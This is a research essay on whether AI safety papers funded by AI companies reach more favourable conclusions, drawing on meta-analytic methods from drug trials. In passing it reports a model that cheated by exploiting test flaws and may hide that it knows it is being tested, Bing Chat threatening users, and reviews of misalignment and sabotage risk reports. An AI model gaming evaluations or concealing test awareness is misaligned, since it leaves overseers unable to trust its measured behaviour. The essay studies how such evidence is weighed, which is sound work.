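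Some evidence suggests that different kinds of support go with different kinds of research. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, studied 104,226 papers from many sciences that cite AI models. Papers with cloud or model credits from industry were less likely to use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Papers with donated hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to use them. The study does not show that the support caused these choices. If a team put credits and hardware into one category, the two patterns could cancel out.

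Trišović and Sivaloganathan counted both companies and charities as private funders. That works for comparing public and private money, but in AI safety it would put Google and Open Philanthropy in the same group.

Providing access to models may give a company more control over research than providing a grant. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships typically allow only restricted access and require the company's approval before publication. A researcher might also worry about losing access after publishing something that embarrasses the company. In the medical studies, a funder's influence over a trial seemed to matter more than payment alone, so a coder should record, where possible, whether the company could veto or delay publication.

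Equity is harder to see. An author who left a company two years ago may now list a university address but still own shares whose value depends on the company's reputation, and the first page of the paper would not show this.

Coders also need to know whose product a paper tests, as they do with studies by rival drug makers, because OpenAI may benefit when its employees find a flaw in a Google model.

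### Disclosure rules and practice

For a long time, AI conference papers rarely disclosed conflicts of interest. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) searched more than 10,000 papers published at ICML, NeurIPS and a computer vision conference between 2015 and 2019, and found only three with an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. Yet about 15% to 20% of the papers with only academic authors acknowledged some connection to industry.

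Some conferences now have stricter rules. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* requires authors with accepted papers to list all support for the work, including hardware and cloud computing. They must also list other financial relationships from the previous 36 months that could appear to influence what they wrote, such as part-time jobs, sabbaticals at companies and speaking fees. NeurIPS already had such a rule in 2020.

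The NeurIPS rule would cover most of the ties in the table. It doesn't mention equity or access to models. "Financial relationships" is broad enough to include equity, but an author could reasonably think that free access to an unreleased model doesn't count. Authors need not declare an employer they list as their main affiliation, so a coder has to read the affiliations alongside the statement.

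ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* comes closest to what a sponsorship comparison needs. Its main example of a conflict is industry funding for work that evaluates or promotes the funder's own product. Authors must disclose such conflicts at submission, but normally only the program chairs and an integrity chair can see the disclosures. The final version of an accepted paper must include a brief statement of relevant conflicts and funding.

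ICLR is the only one of the three conferences in the 2026 classification that does not require a published statement. Its guidelines for 2027 recommend an ethics statement where a paper raises ethical questions, and they list conflicts of interest and sponsorship among the possible topics. Because this statement is optional, a coder cannot infer anything about funding from its absence. A team that coded papers without a disclosure as independent would probably make more mistakes with ICLR papers than with the others.

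Disclosure rules vary at other conferences as well. ACM FAccT (2026), a conference on the fairness and accountability of computer systems, makes its competing-interests section optional for 2027 but requires every author to say whether they used generative AI to write the paper. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024), which covers the main conferences on language processing, requires authors to disclose relevant affiliations and relationships confidentially when they submit a paper. This may help organizers choose suitable reviewers, but readers don't see the disclosure.

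Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, collected 58,687 papers on natural language processing and used the names of authors' institutions to identify industry affiliations. At least one author had such an affiliation in 27.65% of the papers, and the share peaked at 36% in 2022. Bosten and Kleinberg treat any industry affiliation as a conflict of interest, without assuming that it affected the work.

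Only 1,574 of these papers, about a tenth of those with industry ties, had exclusively industry-affiliated authors. A sponsorship comparison in this field would therefore mostly be between mixed teams and academic ones. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest addressing the lack of disclosure by adding a conflict-of-interest statement or checkbox to the submission form.

Disclosure rules help only if authors follow them. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found no funding section or acknowledgment in 44% of the papers they examined from across the sciences, though some of those papers may have had no funding to report. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that in social media research, many authors with industry ties declared no competing interests even where journals had disclosure rules.

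Language models can read funding statements where papers include them. In a test on 96 papers, GPT-5.1, the model Trišović and Sivaloganathan used, scored between 0.84 and 0.93 on identifying funders and the kind of support they gave, where 1 is perfect and both missed and incorrect items lower the score. A team could probably extract most disclosed funding from a few thousand safety papers with modest manual checking.

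### What studies of AI funding have measured

Researchers studying industry funding of AI research have mostly examined how much research it supports, what that research is about and how often other papers cite it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using acknowledgments to identify industry funding. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

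Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers that listed no funding. Industry-funded papers also cited one another more than expected and cited newer work. These patterns could reflect influence, but companies may also support researchers who are already prominent or work on fast-moving topics. The patterns don't show whether the papers' conclusions suited their funders.

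The share of papers with an industry tie also depends heavily on how the tie is defined. Gnewuch and Ruas found industry funding in 11% of language processing papers from two conferences, ACL and EMNLP. Bosten and Kleinberg found an industry-affiliated author on about a third of papers from the same conferences. The two studies cover different periods, but the results probably differ mainly because companies pay their own researchers' salaries, which seldom appear in the acknowledgments.

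Strauss and colleagues compared the topics of corporate and academic papers. Corporate papers increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias had become almost entirely academic. Only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones dealt with a group of high-stakes problems in products already in use, such as misinformation, persuasion and medical advice. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have commercial reasons to avoid research that could hurt their products. If so, a comparison of conclusions would miss part of the effect of funding, because it can include only the papers that companies chose to write.

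Studies of AI safety research measure other things. Delaney and colleagues sorted company papers by topic and considered how each kind of research might help a company's reputation, products or dealings with regulators. Silva recorded the methods and evidence that safety papers use and the harms they mention. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how much safety papers engage with research on AI ethics.

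No study appears to have coded whether the conclusions of AI safety papers favor their funders. Searches of the main preprint server for AI research found none, though one could have appeared elsewhere. Bosten and Kleinberg leave to future work the related question of whether papers with industry authors present their findings differently. They have released the full text of the papers in their dataset, so another team could start studying this now.

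## Whether AI safety papers are comparable enough to pool

Pooling AI safety papers would be informative only if they addressed similar enough questions that funding could explain why their conclusions differ. Papers that measure how a particular model does on a particular test come fairly close to meeting this condition, but most papers that propose a method or argue for a policy do not.

### What drug trials have in common

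Nearly every drug trial has a named product, a comparator such as a placebo or a rival drug, an outcome measured in every patient, and a company that earns more if the product looks good. A coder can use the product and the commercial interest to identify which result favors the sponsor. The comparator and the outcome make results comparable across studies. In AI safety papers, the coder can often identify the favorable result but can't compare it with results from other papers. For example, a company that tests its own model has an obvious interest in the result, but it may use a test that nobody else has run.

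AI safety papers probably differ most from medical studies in the outcomes they measure. Doctors broadly agree on what counts as a heart attack, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model behave better or only taught it to do well on the benchmark. Cotra also thinks that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, which would also make them hard to code as favorable or unfavorable.

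### Papers that propose a method

Researchers seldom write up safety methods that failed, so method papers usually conclude that the method works. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) is a typical example from the edge of the field. Farrag argues that AI-written software is unreliable mainly because developers specify what they want too loosely. The paper proposes managing AI coding tools through detailed specifications, and illustrates the approach with a four-month pilot in three software teams.

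Someone coding the paper for a meta-analysis would record that the method works, but it is unclear which company that favors. Farrag evaluates Spec Kit, among other tools. Spec Kit is free software from GitHub, which also sells the coding assistant Copilot. GitHub benefits from praise for Spec Kit but not from the claim that AI assistants can make software less dependable. Farrag, who invented the framework, has the most to gain from the conclusion.

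Researchers want the methods they invent to work whoever funds them, so nearly all method papers will be favorable, whether company-funded or independent. Any difference between the two groups' rates of favorable conclusions would therefore be small, and a team would need hundreds of papers to detect it.

The verdict also depends on which outcome the researchers choose to measure. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which researchers at X, then called Twitter, tested fact-checking notes written by users. People engaged less with a post once it carried a note. But the researchers counted engagement only after the note appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened. Counting all the sharing would have made the notes look much less useful.

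A team could avoid some of this problem by coding the size of the improvement. If ten papers tested defenses for the same model against the same set of attacks, the share of attacks each defense stopped would be comparable across funders. But the improvements are not on a common scale when authors pick their own attacks and baseline.

### Papers that measure a model

The nearest equivalent of a drug trial is a paper that measures a named model on a named hazard, because it has a product, an outcome and a company with a stake in the result. The number it reports can depend heavily on scoring rules, though.

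METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need to do it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to measure because it often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests instead of doing the tasks. According to LayerLens' *The Score on the Box*, METR got 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, even though all three are for the same model on the same set of tasks.

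It is also unclear which of these estimates OpenAI would prefer. A company would want a high figure when selling coding agents and a low one when assuring a regulator that its model is not dangerous. If the meta-analysis's coders decide which interest applies after seeing the estimate, they can call any of the three favorable.

Another figure for the same model has this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for the earlier GPT-5.5. LayerLens suspects that the newer model conceals its awareness better, which would be unfavorable to OpenAI. But the drop would be favorable if the model really notices tests less often, because its test results would then be more trustworthy.

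It is clearer which result a sponsor would prefer when a paper tests for a specific danger. A developer would presumably rather find that its model cannot help someone make a biological weapon. But a test run with little effort can miss that ability, much as a drug trial with too few patients tends to miss side effects. Whoever codes the papers would therefore need to record how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability, for example whether they gave the model tools and many attempts.

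### Arguments and forecasts

AI safety papers that argue for a policy or predict a risk don't test a product or measure an outcome. A reviewer can still record which side they take, as one team did with letters and editorials on tobacco harm reduction. But it was clear which side a tobacco company would favor in that debate, and it may be less clear which side an AI company would favor.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that independent auditors should get deep access to AI companies' confidential information to check the companies' safety claims. None of the almost 50 authors lists a leading AI developer as an affiliation, so a coder would put the paper in the independent group. The conclusion looks unfavorable to AI companies, because audits are costly and intrusive. But Brundage and colleagues also expect audits to encourage investment in AI and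 its use in sensitive fields, which the companies would welcome. Some of the authors work for organizations that might carry out such audits, including METR and UL Solutions, a product-testing company, so they may have a clearer interest in the conclusion than any AI developer does.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating AI can delay useful rules and protect the industry, so it is easy to code as unfavorable to AI companies. The paper it criticizes, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, is harder to code. It argues that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence, and Casper and colleagues report that five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and a cofounder of the software company Databricks, had undisclosed ties to companies. But it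 also calls for model evaluations and incident reporting. Coders would therefore classify it as favorable to the companies if they looked for resistance to regulation, but unfavorable if they looked for support for oversight.

These papers aren't independent observations either, because Rishi Bommasani, first author of the criticized paper, and Stephen Casper, first author of the critique, both helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*.

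Warnings about catastrophe are the hardest conclusions to code as favorable or unfavorable to a sponsor. Cotra notes that leaders within the AI industry now want to slow development because they fear losing control of the technology. If a company's employee writes that AI could be catastrophic, the warning may hurt sales, but it may also advertise how powerful the company's models are or build support for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. A suspicious coder could count both warnings and reassurances as favorable, which would make the comparison uninformative. Papers about a specific bill would be easier to code, because companies often state publicly whether they support it.

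### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Even a document about one company's models can contain several verdicts. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic bases its case about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, on eight numbered claims, two of which have four parts each. Anthropic claims, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that it has considered the right threats.

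Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". How a coder classifies the review depends on the question:

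| Question | METR's answer | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Was the risk low? | Yes, as a best guess | Favorable to Anthropic |
| Did Anthropic's evidence confidently rule out misalignment? | No | Unfavorable |
| Would Anthropic's methods have detected a higher risk? | METR was not confident of this | Unfavorable |
| Were safeguards and alignment training the main reason for the low risk? | No, limited capabilities were | Unfavorable |

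The choice of what to code could determine the result of a meta-analysis. Suppose a team had ten company reports that confidently argued the risk was low, and ten outside reviews like this one. If the team coded whether the risk was low, all twenty documents would be favorable and the risk ratio would be 1. Only the company reports would be favorable if it coded whether the evidence was adequate, and the ratio would be infinite.

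Whether METR's review counts as favorable depends on which medical coding rule is used. It is not favorable under the strict rule that Als-Nielsen's team used for drug trials, which required a recommendation without reservations, but it probably is under the loose rule for the most-cited trials, which accepted a benefit in a single subgroup. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, included both verdicts in one heading, "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

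METR's other reviews of Anthropic are similarly mixed. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about the company's February report, concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. The November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), accepts that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The October and November reviews count as favorable if the test is whether they found the risk to be low, but none of the three does if reservations disqualify a review.

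It is also hard to say whether METR belongs in the independent group. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's check. A veto can still distort the published record, because readers would not see a blocked review. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties could not audit a client. But METR is willing to publish criticism, which suggests that it does not simply serve Anthropic. Coders should probably put reviews that depend on a company's permission in a separate category.

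The October review has one advantage for this comparison because Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they and Anthropic were interpreting the same evidence. Differences in the model, the test or the prompts cannot explain why the reviewers were less confident than Anthropic. Medical researchers can rarely isolate differences in interpretation this clearly, and a collection of company reports with matching outside reviews would be worth coding for that reason alone.

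Readers can't always check which side interpreted the evidence better. METR got much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, so a coder could still classify them.

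### When developers and outsiders run the same test

Another way to detect bias is to compare a developer's results with an outside group's results from the same test on the same model. The available comparisons mostly concern ability rather than danger, and many involve older models.

Epoch AI, a research group, compared the scores developers reported on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with scores from its own runs. For each developer, it used the best-performing model it had tested among those released from 2023 to 2025. Most of the reported scores were close to Epoch's, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration was rare. This is the most useful evidence of its kind, because the other examples tend to be cases people noticed when the scores disagreed.

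One of those cases is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported 65% on the hardest part of GPQA, while Epoch AI averaged 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in evaluation settings but could not identify them exactly, since testers often do not report their prompts. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes a similar gap on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where OpenAI reported 76.3% for GPT-5.1 and Epoch got 68%. It attributes the difference to the scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and use tools.

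Test scores can differ by several points without any bias. The Decoder reports that one model's score ranged from 74% to 80% when Epoch varied the configuration. Popular testing programs also have different default temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. A developer has a legitimate reason to use the scaffold that gets the most out of its model. When a test measures a dangerous capability, the developer has the opposite incentive, because a poorly chosen scaffold would make the model look safer.

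Companies and outside testers sometimes test different models under the same name. OpenAI's o3 did worse in outside tests of advanced mathematics in 2025 than the company had suggested. BusinessGhana reports that one test used 180 problems and the other 290, and that the released versions of o3 were smaller than the one outsiders had tested before its release. A coder who matched papers only by the name "o3" would mistake these differences for exaggeration by OpenAI.

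Farrag's review of AI coding tools shows how misleading a comparison can be when the tests differ even more. GitHub found that developers finished tasks about 55% faster with its own product, Google measured a 21% speedup, and METR found that 16 experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI. METR's programmers were working on mature software, where checking the AI's work takes longer, whereas the larger gains came from small, well-defined tasks. Comparing the results only by funder would make this look like a huge effect of company funding. The figures also come from older tools, so they are weak evidence of how much AI helps programmers today.

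#### Companies testing each other's models

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists four OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's, and reports that both companies relaxed some external safeguards for the tests. The results therefore apply to models with weaker safeguards than ordinary users encounter.

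Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic had more concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially over misuse. VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models good at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules) and found general chat models such as GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. Anthropic therefore praised a competitor's products, and OpenAI acknowledged a weakness in one of its own. But each company knew the other would publish too, which may have made both more careful than usual.

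An exchange like this could measure favoritism quite precisely if both companies reported matching numbers. Here are invented rates of harmful answers:

| | Claude model | GPT model | Gap in Claude's favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| OpenAI's tests | 14% | 16% | 2 points |

If neither company's tests favored its own model, the two gaps should be about equal. They differ by 8 points, so on average each company's tests favor its own model by 4 points. The calculation works even if one company's tests are harsher on every model, because it compares two models within each set of tests. The result would not prove dishonesty, because a company may train its models to avoid the failures that its own tests measure.

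### A workable protocol

A team could make a sponsorship comparison credible by restricting it to papers that measure models and by settling the awkward choices in advance:

1. Group papers that test the same model for the same hazard with the same test. Record the model version, prompts, tools, access and safeguards, and split a group if these differ much.
2. Write one question for each group, such as "Do the authors conclude that the model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon?"
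3. Before anyone reads the papers' conclusions, decide which answer each funder would prefer and why. Drop any question on which the team cannot agree.
4. Have two people code the answers without seeing the authors, affiliations or funding. Replace the model's name with a letter, because a coder who reads "Claude" knows which company has a stake.
5. Compare company papers with outside papers only inside each group, as medical researchers do when they compare trials of one treatment.
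6. Treat papers with shared authors as related. If METR wrote most of the outside papers, the comparison is largely between METR and the companies.
7. Register the whole plan publicly before coding starts.

The plan should also specify what counts as a finding, since researchers may accept weaker evidence for favorable results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers accepted results at the 10% significance level in a study of benefits to well-being. In a study of Facebook and the 2020 election, leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Trump by 2.6% (P = 0.015), but the P value rose to 0.076 after correction for multiple comparisons, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. The correction may well have been good practice, but coders who accept each paper's own threshold would judge benefits and harms by different standards. They should instead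 apply one rule to the published numbers.

The analysis is simple when each group contains one company paper and one outside paper. Pairs with matching conclusions provide no evidence about funding, so the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio depends only on the pairs that differ. If only the company paper is favorable in 15 pairs and only the outside paper is favorable in 5, the odds ratio is 15 ÷ 5, or 3. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

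To detect a difference between favorable rates of 80% and 60% with 80% power, a team would need about 84 pairs if paired papers were no more likely to agree than unpaired ones. They should agree more often, because they measure the same model. If only 24% of pairs disagreed, 45 pairs would be enough, but that is still 90 papers. The conference literature has only 55 papers on dangerous capabilities, and few of them are likely to match this closely. The team would have to add company reports and outside evaluations published elsewhere.

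A pooled analysis would also need a rule for repeated documents. METR (2026) reviewed February and March versions of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Keeping only the earliest version, as Yank and colleagues did with meta-analyses, would avoid counting one assessment twice.

### Findings that companies do not publish

The most serious objection to such comparisons is that companies may not release unwelcome findings. Drug companies can also hide failed trials, but researchers can often detect the omission by checking a public register, as Oostrom did with antidepressants. AI safety has no register of planned studies, so nobody can count the unreleased ones.

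Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from social media, a paper by Facebook employees reporting that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts at once. Facebook has presumably tried many measures against hate speech, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper from the company about one that failed. In AI, Casper and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened users after its launch in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them.

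A register would solve only part of this problem, because a company with plenty of users and data can try several designs in private and then register the one that produces the result it wants. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make this point about social media companies, and it applies at least as well to AI developers, who can rerun a test on their own model whenever they like.

Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. If a company allows publication only when it likes the result, outside papers will look too favorable as well. The measured gap between company and outside papers could then understate the effect of company influence, or even disappear.

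How much this objection matters depends on how the result is used. The comparison could still show whether published company papers are more reassuring than outside ones, but it would be poor evidence of whether company researchers distort their findings, because selective publication could produce the same difference. A team could also look for omissions in the companies' own reports, for example by checking whether a hazard test that a company ran on one model is missing from the report on the next.

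### Rerunning tests instead of pooling papers

Another objection is that pooling is unnecessary because AI tests are easier to repeat than drug trials. Repeating a drug trial takes years and hundreds of patients, while anyone with access to an AI model can often repeat a test in a day. If the scores differ, they can change one setting at a time until they find out why, which explains the difference more directly than any meta-analysis could.

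Reruns also need a smaller sample. Suppose a developer's score and an outside score for the same model typically differ by 5 points in either direction because of settings, and a team wants 80% power to detect an average exaggeration of 2 points. It would need

n = 7.85 × (5 ÷ 2)² ≈ 49 models,

whereas the running example needs 158 papers to detect a gap of 20 percentage points in favorable conclusions. For models that the public can use, then, rerunning is clearly the better way to check a developer's numbers.

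But outsiders can't rerun every test. Some of the most important tests concern models that companies use only internally, and Anthropic's August report covers an unreleased model, which it calls Model 2. METR could assess the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) only because all four companies took part. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside can test it again. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its software can make an assessment misleading within days or weeks, so a later rerun may test something different.

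Missing details are another obstacle to pooling. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, but acknowledges that METR left its prompts and code out of a report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Testers may have good reason to withhold some material, such as questions about biological weapons.

A rerun also checks only the reported score. It cannot show whether a company avoided a more worrying test or described an ordinary score too generously. If reruns kept confirming developers' scores while blinded coders still found company papers more reassuring than outside papers about the same models, the difference would have to come mainly from which findings the companies published and how they described them.
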